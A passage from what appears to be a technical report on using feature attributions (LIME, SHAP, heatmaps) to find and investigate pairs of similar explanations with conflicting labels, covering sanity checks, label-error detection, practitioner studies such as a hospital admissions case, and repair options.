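### Reasons that the explanation leaves out

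A short explanation can create a conflict, as the one-word display of "bad" and "not bad" did. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem in a classifier of toxic comments. When the classifier wrongly called a comment toxic, SHAP sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. If the classifier labels another comment with the same word non-toxic, the highlighted word doesn't explain why the labels differ.

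Software can also shorten explanations before they are displayed. By default, KernelSHAP runs a feature-selection step that, Patel notes, can set attributions to exactly zero and break the additive property. When this happens, the L1 limit on the gap between scores no longer holds. Patel could turn this step off without making the estimates unreliable because there were only 12 features.

A default setting in LIME could cause false alarms in tabular data. LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles and explains the prediction by which bins the input falls into. Two inputs in the same bin for every feature should therefore get almost the same explanation apart from noise, though Patel doesn't test this. Suppose one income bin runs from $35,000 to $50,000, and a bank's model approves loans from $42,000. Two otherwise identical applicants who earn $40,000 and $45,000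 would get different labels and nearly identical explanations, even though the model separates them by a clear rule.

Correlated features cause a different problem. KernelSHAP and LIME change features separately, so they run the model on combinations that almost never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Sarpong and Commey list implausible explanations as a common result. The model's scores for these unrealistic inputs can add the same large attribution to both explanations in a pair, making them look more alike than they would with only realistic inputs.

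Correlated words can also hide conflicts. If "customer" and "service" nearly always occur together, a method that displays only one word might show "customer" for one complaint and "service" for another. The explanations then don't overlap, even though the model relies on the same evidence for both complaints.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Some image explanations mostly follow the edges and textures of the picture. Two photographs of birds on branches may then have similar heatmaps whatever labels the network gives them. If the labels differ, a search will report a conflict that is not evidence of confusion in the network.

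Researchers test for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, usually starting at the layers nearest the output, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend much on what those layers learned. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) found that several methods failed this test. Those methods, such as guided backpropagation, change the rules for passing signals backwards through the network.

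In recent tests, some explanations still changed little after part of the model was randomized. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomized the final classifier of a crop-disease model and compared heatmaps for 40 pictures from apple classes before and after. The rank correlation with the original heatmaps was 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and 0.39 for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal feature maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the weights in the last three layers of an image network, and SplitLRP's explanations still had a correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

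The similarity measure can hide this failure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its original after full randomization, even though the overlap between their top 10% of image patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth heatmaps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places, so a search that uses this measure could flag almost any pair of them.

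High similarity after randomization doesn't always mean the method is useless. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites earlier work showing that some of the input's structure survives in a network with random upper layers, which can keep the similarity deceptively high. Failing the randomization test is still a reason to try another method before searching for pairs.

An explanation can also fail to distinguish between classes. When a two-class model's scores are probabilities, the explanations for the two classes are exact opposites, so a heatmap of the gradient's absolute size is identical for both. The heatmap may show where the model is sensitive, but not which label a region supports.

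### Mislabelled training examples

Adebayo and colleagues' tests give reasons to doubt that conflicting pairs can reveal wrong labels. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs after flipping 10% of the training labels. They compared the heatmap of a mislabelled image with the heatmap of the same image from a network trained on its correct label. For every method tested, including LIME and KernelSHAP, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two heatmaps was between 0.73 and 0.99. They concluded that these explanations might not be effective for identifying mislabelled examples.

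Part of that similarity may be legitimate. The network's training accuracy was 93.2%. If that was measured against the flipped labels, the network must have learned at least 32% of them, but it could have failed to learn the rest. When a network still classifies a mislabelled dog as a dog, its heatmap should look the same as before.

Attributions can reveal that a model uses the wrong part of an image, even if they don't reveal that the image has the wrong label. When the researchers put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, the network learned to rely on the backgrounds, and the heatmaps highlighted them.

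Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and decide whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale. The participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 out of 5 for the three methods, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They were less certain about the model that relied on backgrounds. Some recommended it, although most participants said the heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected.

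Most people can recognise a dog, so participants might rely more on explanations in an unfamiliar field. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the participants with trained programs and found that they could detect the label errors from the model's prediction alone. With heatmaps, the programs were only 50–65% accurate. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), a study of species identification with 1,200 participants, explanations made people copy the model's prediction more often, even when it was wrong.

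This evidence is indirect for conflicting pairs, because Adebayo and colleagues compared one image under two models, not two images under one model. If a model ignores a wrong label, its prediction differs from the label, and a developer can find the example by listing such disagreements, without any explanations. If the model has learned the wrong label, it might predict "bird" for a dog whose heatmap looks like those of other dogs. That dog and a correctly classified one would form a conflicting pair, so searching for such pairs could find the error where looking at single heatmaps fails. But heatmaps that hardly respond to labels would also match for many ordinary birds and dogs in similar poses, and the mislabelled dog could be lost among those pairs.

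Newer work looks for label errors in how a model trains instead of in its explanations. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers until the models had learned 99–100% of the wrong labels. About 40% of the labels were wrong in the noisiest human-labelled version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Checking for predictions that differed from the labels found at most 1% of the errors.

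Their own method examines the gradient for each training example, which shows how the model's weights would have to change to fit the example's label better. The gradient shrinks once the model has learned the label, but its pattern across the weights is still useful. If a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", its gradient pattern fits the average for dogs poorly, and the fit improves when the program relabels the picture "cat". On the same CIFAR-10 labels, this test flagged 61–72% of the errors, and 97–98% of its flags were correct. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, it found only 31–45% of the errors. The paper is a preliminary version and doesn't test input attributions like those of LIME and SHAP, but it suggests that a developer with access to the training data has better ways to look for label errors.

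Li and colleagues found that self-influence, which measures how strongly a training example affects the model's prediction for that same example, loses much of its value once the model has fitted the wrong labels. This qualifies the earlier optimism of Adebayo and colleagues, who called self-influence promising after a small test in which they had to check an average of 11% of the training set. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) also used it to look for errors after changing 10% of the labels. In Li and colleagues' experiments, after two passes through the data, even the ordinary training loss separated right from wrong labels well, so it is worth saving an early copy of the model.

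In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) link each prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this method identifies harmful training examples behind misclassifications and reveals shortcuts that ordinary attributions miss.

### Why two methods flag different pairs

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then measured how much six methods disagreed on tabular data, text and images.

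On data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one method's ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other's. The methods agreed better on which features were in the top five, but there were only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

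For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the explanations, so random noise can't account for most of the disagreement.

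One cause is that explanation methods measure different things. Suppose a bank's model calculates an applicant's score as income minus debt, both in units of $10,000, and approves applicants who score above zero. Income and debt both average 5. The model approves an applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 4, who scores 4, and rejects one with an income of 3 and a debt of 6, who scores −3.

| Explanation | Approved applicant | Rejected applicant | Cosine |
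|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for each feature | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.00 |
| Slope times value | (8, −4) | (3, −6) | 0.80 |
| SHAP value | (3, 1) | (−2, −1) | −0.99 |

With its binning turned off, LIME reports slopes, which show how fast the score changes with each feature. It rescales them by how widely each feature varies, but in this model they are still the same for everyone. A search using LIME would therefore flag every pair of an approved and a rejected applicant. Multiplying by the feature values, as Nguyen and Ghose do, doesn't solve the problem, because both applicants have positive incomes and debts. Subtracting each feature's average before multiplying gives the SHAP values, which correctly show that income and debt both helped one applicant and hurt the other.

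Practitioners have no settled way to resolve such disagreements. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient×Input (each input's slope times its value) in only 7.0%. They often said they chose a method because of its theory, its publication date, or because its result matched their intuition. Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model.

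### Chance matches among 19,900 pairs

Some explanations will match by chance because the method compares so many pairs. A sample of 200 inputs contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If the model assigns one label to half the inputs and another label to the rest, 10,000 of those pairs have different labels.

Suppose there are 20 features, and each explanation's top five are chosen at random. Two explanations then have about a 0.5% chance of sharing at least four of the five, so 10,000 pairs would produce about 49 matches. Real explanations will produce more, because a few features, such as income in a lending model, appear near the top for almost everyone.

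Hwang and colleagues address a related problem by generating random attributions and rankings and using the distances between them as a reference. A developer could do the same for conflicting pairs, ideally with random rankings in which each feature reaches the top as often as it does in the real ones.

The pairs aren't independent. One faulty explanation takes part in 199 comparisons and can produce many flags, so 20 flags that share an input may amount to only one piece of evidence.

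Standard statistical corrections are hard to use at this scale. Patel uses Holm's procedure, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows and doesn't require the tests to be independent. With 10,000 pairs and an overall error rate of 5%, the closest match would need a p-value of at most 0.000005. A test that estimates p-values by random shuffling would need about 200,000 shuffles to reach that level. It is more practical to use the search to list candidates and then examine the best ones with new data.

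### Checks on a flagged pair

Researchers have published versions of the first three checks below for judging explanations in general. This report proposes applying them to conflicting pairs, and also proposes the test with shuffled labels.

The easiest check is to recompute the explanations of both inputs, perhaps five times, with new random seeds and new background samples. Reusing the old seed would reproduce the old errors. The closest of 10,000 pairs is probably close partly by chance, so the distance between its explanations will tend to grow when they are recomputed. The developer should also measure how much each input's explanation varies between runs, which Patel calls the noise floor. If an input's explanations differ from each other as much as they differ from those of its supposed match, the method needs more samples before the comparison means much.

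Explanations that barely change between runs can still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising SHAP's background data with a clustering method made repeated runs more alike, but could also produce explanations far from those based on all the background data. Repeating runs can therefore reveal noise but not a consistent bias.

The next check therefore uses a second explanation method, preferably one that works differently. KernelSHAP and LIME both run the model on unrealistic inputs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Before comparing the results, the developer should explain the same class with both methods and convert slopes to contributions. Krishna and colleagues often found that explanation methods disagree, so a match that appears with only one method may still be real, but it deserves a lower priority.

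*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows two versions of SHAP, LIME and a set of rules side by side, so that users can judge by eye whether they agree. Three specialists evaluated the tool and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions. But it displays averages over groups of similar feature values, so a developer would have to adapt it to compare two particular inputs.

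The third check tests the model directly by altering the highlighted features and running the model again. In the invented review classifier, deleting "bad" raises the score of "The food was bad" from −0.5 to 1.0 and that of "The food was not bad" from 0.3 to 1.8. Both scores rise by 1.5, so "bad" matters equally in both reviews. But the gap between them is still 0.8, so something else must explain the different labels. Deleting "not" from the second review closes the gap and changes its label.

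Changing inputs is a common way to test explanations, but Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which such tests ranked explanation methods inconsistently. Deleting a word can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. A developer can also try replacing the word with a plausible alternative, such as "fine" for "bad", and should be cautious if deletion and replacement have very different effects.

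Finally, the developer can compare the flagged pair with others in the sample. As with the cutoffs described earlier, the distance between the pair shouldn't be much larger than the usual distance between neighbours with the same label. Researchers have used a similar comparison for explanations from two models.

To test the whole search, the developer can keep the explanations fixed, shuffle the predicted labels many times, and count the conflicts each time. Suppose 300 of the 19,900 pairs are within the cutoff and the labels are evenly split. After shuffling, an average of about 151 of the 300 pairs will have different labels. With common-class explanations, the real count should be much lower, because inputs with similar reasons should usually get the same label. If it is 20, the explanations match the labels well, and the 20 exceptions are worth reading. If it is close to 151, similarity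 between explanations is almost unrelated to the label, and the developer should change the explanation method or the similarity measure before anyone reads the pairs.

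## How practitioners investigate flagged cases

Once a flagged pair still appears in repeated runs and with a second explanation method, someone has to read the two inputs and work out why their labels differ. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes this kind of work at NYU Langone Medical Center, where visualisation researchers spent a year with a machine-learning expert and a doctor.

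The team wanted to predict, early in an emergency-room visit, whether the hospital would admit the patient. Preparing a hospital bed takes about two hours, and the patient occupies an emergency-room bed in the meantime, so an early prediction would let staff start sooner. The earliest recorded clue is the medication the doctor orders. The first dataset covered 5,980 patients, 28% of whom were admitted, and recorded only which of 398 medications each patient received. The team trained on 1,196 patients and tested on 4,784, an unusually large test set that gave them many predictions to inspect.

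They trained four models and focused on a neural network with a test AUC of 0.80. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Removing medications until the prediction changes

To explain a prediction, a program removes medications from the patient's record one at a time until the predicted label changes. At each step, it picks the one whose removal changes the score most. The explanation is the set of removed medications.

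Suppose a patient received vancomycin, sodium chloride and ibuprofen, and the model gives a score of 0.80 against a threshold of 0.53. Removing vancomycin lowers the score the most, to 0.62. Removing sodium chloride as well lowers it to 0.45, which changes the prediction from admission to discharge. The explanation is then "vancomycin, sodium chloride".

Krause and colleagues adapted this method from Martens and Provost, whose version returns no explanation for some inputs. Krause and colleagues wanted an explanation for every patient, so if the label never changes, their program lists all the patient's medications. They then grouped patients whose explanations contain exactly the same medications. This avoids choosing a similarity measure or cutoff, but it puts "sodium chloride" and "sodium chloride, morphine" in separate groups.

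The largest group involved sodium chloride, an intravenous fluid that only hydrates the patient when given alone. The model predicted admission for some of these patients and discharge for others, so the group contained conflicting pairs. Individual records showed that the model predicted admission when the patient had also received other drugs, and discharge when sodium chloride was the only one.

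Krause and colleagues attribute the mixture to these other drugs, but the program's rule for labels that never change could also have contributed. If a patient received only sodium chloride and the model still predicts discharge without it, the program lists sodium chloride anyway. The program can therefore give the same explanation whether the drug determined the prediction or nothing on the record did.

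A simpler model could help separate the two possibilities. In logistic regression, each medication has a fixed weight that raises or lowers the score. If removing a set of medications changes one patient's prediction from admission to discharge, the set's combined weight must be positive, so removing the same set can't change another patient's prediction from discharge to admission. Any conflict between identical explanations would have to involve a label that never changed. The team's logistic regression had a test AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the neural network's, so it would have been reasonable to use for this check.

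### Conflicting predictions and conflicting outcomes

The team's tool shows each group as a bar. Blue stands for predicted admissions, orange for predicted discharges, and hatching for wrong predictions. A bar with both colours contains conflicting pairs. A bar with one colour and some hatching shows a different problem, in which patients with the same prediction had different true outcomes.

Two groups had this second problem. One had the explanation "ipratropium bromide, albuterol sulfate", two drugs for lung disease, and the other had "sodium chloride, ondansetron, morphine". The patients' records contained no other medications, so the model could not distinguish patients within either group. It predicted discharge for everyone in both groups, but the hospital admitted them at about the same rate as patients overall. A search for different predicted labels would have missed both groups.

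The analysts found them by sorting groups by an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (admitted ÷ not admitted, in the group) ÷ (admitted ÷ not admitted, among everyone else)

An odds ratio of one means that the hospital admitted the group's patients at the same rate as everyone else, so belonging to the group doesn't help predict the outcome. The tool labels groups with ratios close to one "uncertain". It also draws a 95% confidence interval for each ratio, in red if the interval includes one. In a test set of 4,784 patients with 27% admitted, a group with 14 admissions and 26 discharges would have an odds ratio of 1.46 and an interval from about 0.76 to 2.80. With 140 admissions and 260 discharges, the interval would be about 1.22 to 1.87, so a red interval may only mean that the group is small. The team set aside groups of fewer than 20 patients before sorting.

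The odds ratio uses only true outcomes, which limits its value for finding model confusion. Suppose a group has 100 patients. The model predicts admission for 20, and the hospital admits 18 of them. The model predicts discharge for the other 80, and the hospital admits 9 of them. The model is right about 89 of the 100 patients. But the hospital admitted 27% of the group, and if it admits other patients at a similar rate, the odds ratio is about one and the group looks uninformative. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that merging different predictions can distort the ratio. Calculating it separately for each predicted label would avoid this.

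The sort can also miss difficult groups. If the hospital admitted exactly half of a group, the odds ratio would be about 2.7, and the tool would treat membership in the group as a sign of admission. But a model that gave every patient in the group the same label would be wrong half the time.

### What the hospital team changed

Another group with a ratio near one had the explanation "diatrizoate meglumine", a contrast agent that patients receive before a scan. The model often misclassified these patients, which made sense to the doctor because an order for the agent shows that somebody wanted a scan, but the decision to admit depends on the scan's results. In the tool's view of individual records, which sorts medications by how well they separate the labels, the team saw possible ways to tell these patients apart. They rejected them because a rule that fits a few test patients would probably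 fail on new ones.

They concluded that the model needed information about the final diagnosis and collected a new dataset of 154,580 patients with 1,709 medications and 15,422 diagnoses. A model trained only on the new medication data did worse than the original, with a test AUC of 0.68. When the team grouped the explanations, the largest group had 62,776 test patients with no recorded medication, about half of the test set, while the next largest had 2,011.

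Krause and colleagues suspected a recording error, and the admission rate supports this. The hospital admitted 11,394 of these patients, or 18%, close to the overall rate of 20%. If the patients had really needed no medication, the rate should have been much lower. Excluding these patients returned the AUC to 0.80.

Adding diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88 even with the unmedicated patients included, and the ambiguous medication groups disappeared. But diagnoses had replaced medications in almost all the explanations. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the model was mostly looking up how often each diagnosis leads to admission, and its prediction came too late to save much time arranging a bed. This problem is called label leakage because the inputs already contain much of the answer.

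The team judged the medication-only model more useful despite its lower accuracy, because it made predictions early and the doctors now knew which ones to distrust. This is a single case study, and its two domain experts are also co-authors. It didn't measure whether the tool helped anyone find problems faster or more accurately.

The case suggests four things to check for any flagged pair: whether the raw inputs differ, whether the labels are right, what information is missing, and whether the conflict recurs. It makes sense to start with the first because it requires only the two inputs and the model.

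### Do the raw inputs differ?

The developer should compare the two inputs as the model receives them, after any shortening, rounding or resizing. If a program cuts long reviews to 200 words, the sentence that seems to distinguish two reviews may never reach the model.

The next step is to find out which difference matters. *The Dynamics of Explainability* (Pawar, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2024) presents a dashboard that helps with a related problem. It explains one patient's prediction at a time, but lets the user choose which other patients SHAP uses as a reference, such as only those with the same predicted class or only those with a different one.

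The demonstration uses 297 heart-disease records. The model predicted that one 41-year-old patient was healthy, with a probability of 0.72. She had one affected major vessel, which was the average in the training data, so ordinary SHAP gave little sense of why the count mattered. Among patients with the other classification, the average was two, and raising her count to two changed the prediction. Changing her fasting blood sugar from normal to high raised the probability that she was healthy to 0.87, a result that a doctor should question.

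The dashboard doesn't search for conflicting pairs, and using it on both members of a pair could be misleading. The "patients with a different classification" would be sick patients for one member and healthy patients for the other, so the two explanations would start from different base values. Pawar and colleagues present only demonstrations and plan user studies with healthcare professionals.

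Their idea does suggest a simple test for a pair, using one input as the only reference for the other. The SHAP values then add up to the difference between the two scores, and features with the same value in both inputs get zero. In the invented review classifier, explaining "The food was not bad" with "The food was bad" as the reference gives "not" a value of 0.8 and every other word zero. For the exclusive-or inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1), the first feature gets the entire difference.

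If the inputs differ in many features, SHAP will divide the credit among them, and some of the mixed inputs it creates may be unrealistic. The test therefore works best for similar pairs. For other pairs, the developer can use each input's nearest unlike neighbour as the reference instead.

### Are the labels right?

The second question needs true labels, preferably from someone who hasn't seen the predictions. In a two-class problem, there are only three possible results:

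| True labels | Predictions | Likely place to look |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Both right | The explanation, which may omit what separates the inputs |
| Different | Both wrong | The training data, where labels or a feature's coding may be reversed |
| The same | One right, one wrong | The difference that changed the prediction |

With more classes, both predictions can also be wrong when the true labels are the same, and one can be right when they differ.

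A wrong prediction may also be a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, offer a way to find such cases by comparing the features a model used with those a person marked as relevant. If G is the set of features that the person marked and S is the set that the explanation highlights, their main measure is

IoU = (number of features in both G and S) ÷ (number in G or S)

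Suppose a person marks 10 words in a review and the explanation highlights 8, including 6 that the person marked. The two sets contain 12 different words, so the IoU is 6/12, or 0.5.

A "confuser" is an input with a high IoU and a wrong prediction, even though the model used the evidence that a person would use. In one example, the explanation covers the vehicle in an image labeled "moped", but the model predicts "motor scooter". The model may be unable to tell these classes apart, but a person might also struggle. Boggust and colleagues treat the case as a sign of an imprecise label.

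A confuser is a single input, so to form a pair, a developer could look for an image of a similar vehicle that the model correctly classifies as a moped. If the explanations also match, someone who knows the vehicles can judge whether the two images show different things. IoU can't determine this because it measures whether the model used the right region, not what it recognised there.

The method requires people to mark the evidence in every image or text. Boggust and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but could use only images that already had boxes drawn around the object. These boxes also include some background, which can make an explanation look better or worse than it is.

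The same comparison can expose mistakes in the human annotations. One researcher had earlier read through explanations of beer reviews without finding any wrong annotations. The researcher found some when the tool grouped reviews that the model predicted correctly but whose explanations overlapped little with the annotations. This was a 45-minute session with one person, so it doesn't show how often the grouping helps.

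### What information is missing?

Both labels can be right even if nothing in the model's input justifies the difference. Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, found this in a dataset of heartbeat recordings. Their neural network classifies single beats as normal or as one of three irregular types. For each beat, their tool shows the 50 most similar training examples and the labels doctors gave them.

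Some of the neighbours looked almost identical but had different labels. The doctors who labelled each beat had also seen the beats before and after it, but the model had not. Suresh and colleagues presume that this explains the different labels. If so, relabelling each beat in isolation would replace correct labels with guesses, and collecting more recordings of the same kind would add more look-alikes.

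These neighbours are similar in the network's internal representation rather than in their attributions, and their true labels conflict, though their predictions may not. The case still shows that a developer investigating a flagged pair should compare what the annotators saw with what the model receives. One participant who tried the tool suggested, unprompted, that the labels were probably correct but that the model wasn't using all the information behind them.

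Asking an expert how they would tell the two inputs apart also helps. If the expert names something that isn't in the data, the developer has to check whether it would be available when the model makes its prediction. At the hospital, the final diagnosis would not have been available by then.

Sometimes the training data has too few examples of a rare class. Only 2.7% of the heartbeats were supraventricular ectopic beats, which are irregular beats that start above the heart's lower chambers. The network recognised 70.5% of them, although its overall accuracy was 98.3%. Some beats had neighbours that didn't resemble them, partly because there weren't enough similar examples to fill the list. Participants didn't think of this explanation until the researchers told them how rare the class was. A developer can check for this problem by counting the training examples of each class near the flagged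 pair.

### Does the conflict recur?

A single pair rarely shows whether a problem is worth fixing. *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of bird classifiers with 18 practitioners. When the model mistook one lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, only two of them proposed a plausible cause. The others said they had no similar failures to compare it with.

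The hospital tool makes this comparison easy because it groups matching explanations from the start. With other methods, the developer can search for more inputs whose explanations resemble the pair's, then have someone check their labels. The original pair shouldn't count, since it prompted the search. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of inputs, and the search finds five more cases with one error among them. Chance would produce at least one error in 41% of such groups. Fourteen errors among 40 more cases would be much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce about four.

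Comparing the error rate on conflicting pairs with the overall error rate can be misleading, because many of these pairs have scores near the threshold, where models make more mistakes anyway. A fairer comparison uses other inputs with similar scores but different explanations. If their error rate is the same, the problem is with inputs near the threshold in general, not with the particular words or features in the pair.

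The number of cases can also change an expert's judgement of the model. A dermatologist who used Shared Interest to examine a skin-cancer classifier was willing to overlook a few images in which the model relied on the surrounding skin or on other objects. After seeing how many such images there were, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." Some of those objects appeared only in pictures of benign lesions, so the model had learned a shortcut that wouldn't work in a clinic.

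Rare conflicts can still matter. In Balayn and colleagues' study, participants with little experience of image models dismissed some uncommon errors as not worth fixing. More experienced participants pointed out that an error may be rare only because the dataset contains few such cases, and that it may still do harm.

### How practitioners debug a model

Balayn and colleagues planted several faults in a classifier of ten bird species and watched 18 machine-learning practitioners each spend an hour looking for them. For example, every training image of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the model learned to recognise the cactus. The training images of pine grosbeaks showed mostly red males, so the model confused the yellow females with American goldfinches.

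Most participants started from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model predicts each class for each true class. Clicking on an error opened four columns of images, two for the mistakes between the two species (one in each direction) and two for the correct predictions. This layout suits conflicting pairs well because a correctly classified goldfinch appears near one that the model called a grosbeak, with heatmaps for both. By comparing images, participants worked out that the model had misclassified one goldfinch as a grosbeak because the picture's brightness made the bird look red.

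The participants found an average of 3.5 faults and suitable corrections for them, and at least one experienced participant found seven. The average leaves out three experienced participants who found fewer than two because they didn't want to debug by examining features. Balayn and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, so the result shows that people can use these tools to find faults, but not that they find more than they would without them.

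The sessions also showed ways an investigation can go wrong. One participant looked at a few images, decided that the model relied too much on colour in general, and then found support for this in other species without checking which colours or species caused problems. Some assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted was a good reason for the prediction if the prediction was correct and a bad reason if it was wrong. Only two of the 18 participants asked how the program produced the heatmaps, and none considered that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise.

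Participants also tended to overlook correct predictions made for bad reasons, such as the woodpeckers that the model recognised from the cacti, unless the researchers prompted them. Investigating a conflicting pair may help, because it requires examining the correctly classified input as carefully as the misclassified one.

Suresh and colleagues measured a different kind of performance, which was how often people accepted the model's predictions. They recruited 11 physicians and three medical students and compared LIME highlights with their display of neighbours. A third version added an editor for stretching or amplifying parts of the beat. In each version, participants saw eight correct predictions and four wrong ones. The figures are the average shares of predictions with which they agreed:

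| Predictions | LIME highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With LIME, participants agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with correct ones. Seven of them began reasoning towards the right answer but then convinced themselves that the model's wrong answer was correct. The neighbours reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about one case in four per person. This reduction is useful, but the sample is small, and participants who withheld agreement often wanted more information instead of giving the right answer.

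Users can test a suspicion with the editor, but a successful test can also reinforce a mistake. One participant thought the model had classified a beat as ventricular, meaning an irregular beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers, because it was narrow. The participant stretched the beat, saw the neighbours become more normal as expected, and grew more confident in the model. But another participant had noted that ventricular beats should have a broad spike. The edit confirmed how the model behaves, but it didn't show that the model's reasoning was medically sound.

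*A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2018) supports the hospital team's approach of examining explanations in groups. The study used 100 participants and two models of house prices, one trained on biased data in which larger houses tended to be cheaper. Participants saw either tables of single houses or charts that combined many houses, with or without explanations. Significantly more people detected the bias with combined explanations than with single ones. A quarter of all those who found the bias still didn't change their minds about which model to trust.

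This was work in progress, and the statistical evidence is modest. Krause and colleagues report four p-values between 0.031 and 0.098 in their slides. With Holm's correction, the smallest would have to be at most 0.0125, so none of the differences would remain significant.

Single heatmaps also did poorly in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), an online experiment with separate groups of participants. The heatmaps helped people learn some of the image features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers for new images. Practitioners who have a convincing account of a flagged pair can try the same test on themselves by writing down what they expect the model to predict for ten similar inputs before running the model on them.

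## Choosing and testing a repair

A repair that suits one cause of a conflicting pair may do nothing for another. More labels, for example, can't help a model that never receives the fact that separates the two inputs. The most direct repair for each cause is usually the following:

| What the investigation found | Repair |
|---|---|
| Some training labels are wrong | Correct them and recheck similar examples |
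| The model's input lacks a fact that decides the label | Add it as a feature, if it is available at prediction time |
| The training data has few examples of this kind | Label more of them |
| The model relies on something that merely accompanies the label | Add minimally edited examples with a different true label |
| The model can't represent the distinction | Change the model |
| The case is borderline even for experts | Send such cases to a person, or redefine the classes |
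| The explanation omitted what decided the case | Change the explanation method and leave the model alone |

A minimally edited example is an existing input changed just enough to change its true label, such as "The food was good" changed to "The food was not good". Only the edit can account for the new label, so the pair gives the model a clearer signal than two unrelated reviews would. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematically how such pairs affect the number of examples a learner needs, though its illustrations are geometric and logical classes, not text.

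Before collecting new data, it helps to check whether the model can represent the right answers. The invented review classifier from earlier gives each word a fixed weight. It needs a weight for "not" that raises the score to label "The food was bad" negative and "The food was not bad" positive, but one that lowers the score to label "The food was good" positive and "The food was not good" negative. No fixed weight can do both, so even training on thousands of edited reviews wouldn't make the classifier label all four sentences correctly. Adding a feature for the phrase "not good" would solve the problem, and so would using a model that can account for combinations of words.

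### When to leave the model alone

The model needs no repair if both predictions are right and a fuller explanation shows a sensible reason for the difference. The same is true if the model has correctly learned an interaction between features, such as exclusive-or.

Some real errors also aren't worth fixing. If a group makes up 0.1% of inputs and the model is wrong on a fifth of them, a perfect repair raises overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. Retraining could easily lose more than that on other inputs. The repair may still be worthwhile if those errors do serious harm.

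Moving the threshold can give both inputs the same label without retraining, but the new threshold will usually give different labels to other pairs of similar inputs. A developer should move it because the relative harm of false positives and false negatives justifies the change, not to remove a particular conflict.

### Contrastive active learning

If the model needs more examples, the developer still has to choose which ones to label. *Active Learning by Acquiring Contrastive Examples* (Margatina, Vernikos and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called CAL, which looks for texts that have similar representations in the network but receive different predicted probabilities. CAL resembles the search for conflicting pairs but doesn't use explanations.

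For each unlabelled text, the program finds the k closest labelled examples, measuring distance between the lists of numbers with which the network represents whole texts. It then compares the predicted probabilities of the text, Q, with those of each neighbour, P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c))

The sum runs over the classes c. A text's score is the average divergence from its neighbours, and annotators label the highest-scoring texts.

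Suppose a labelled neighbour has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two classes. With natural logarithms, its divergence is 0.03 from a text with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, 0.09 from one with 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 from one with 0.4 and 0.6. Only the last text has a different predicted label, but the method doesn't require the labels to differ. If the first class has a probability of 0.99 for a neighbour and 0.60 for a text, their labels match but their divergence is 0.46. If those probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the labels differ but the divergence is only 0.0008. Nguyen and Ghose's formula would ignore the first of these two pairs and could count the second as a full conflict.

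| | Explanation-based selection | CAL |
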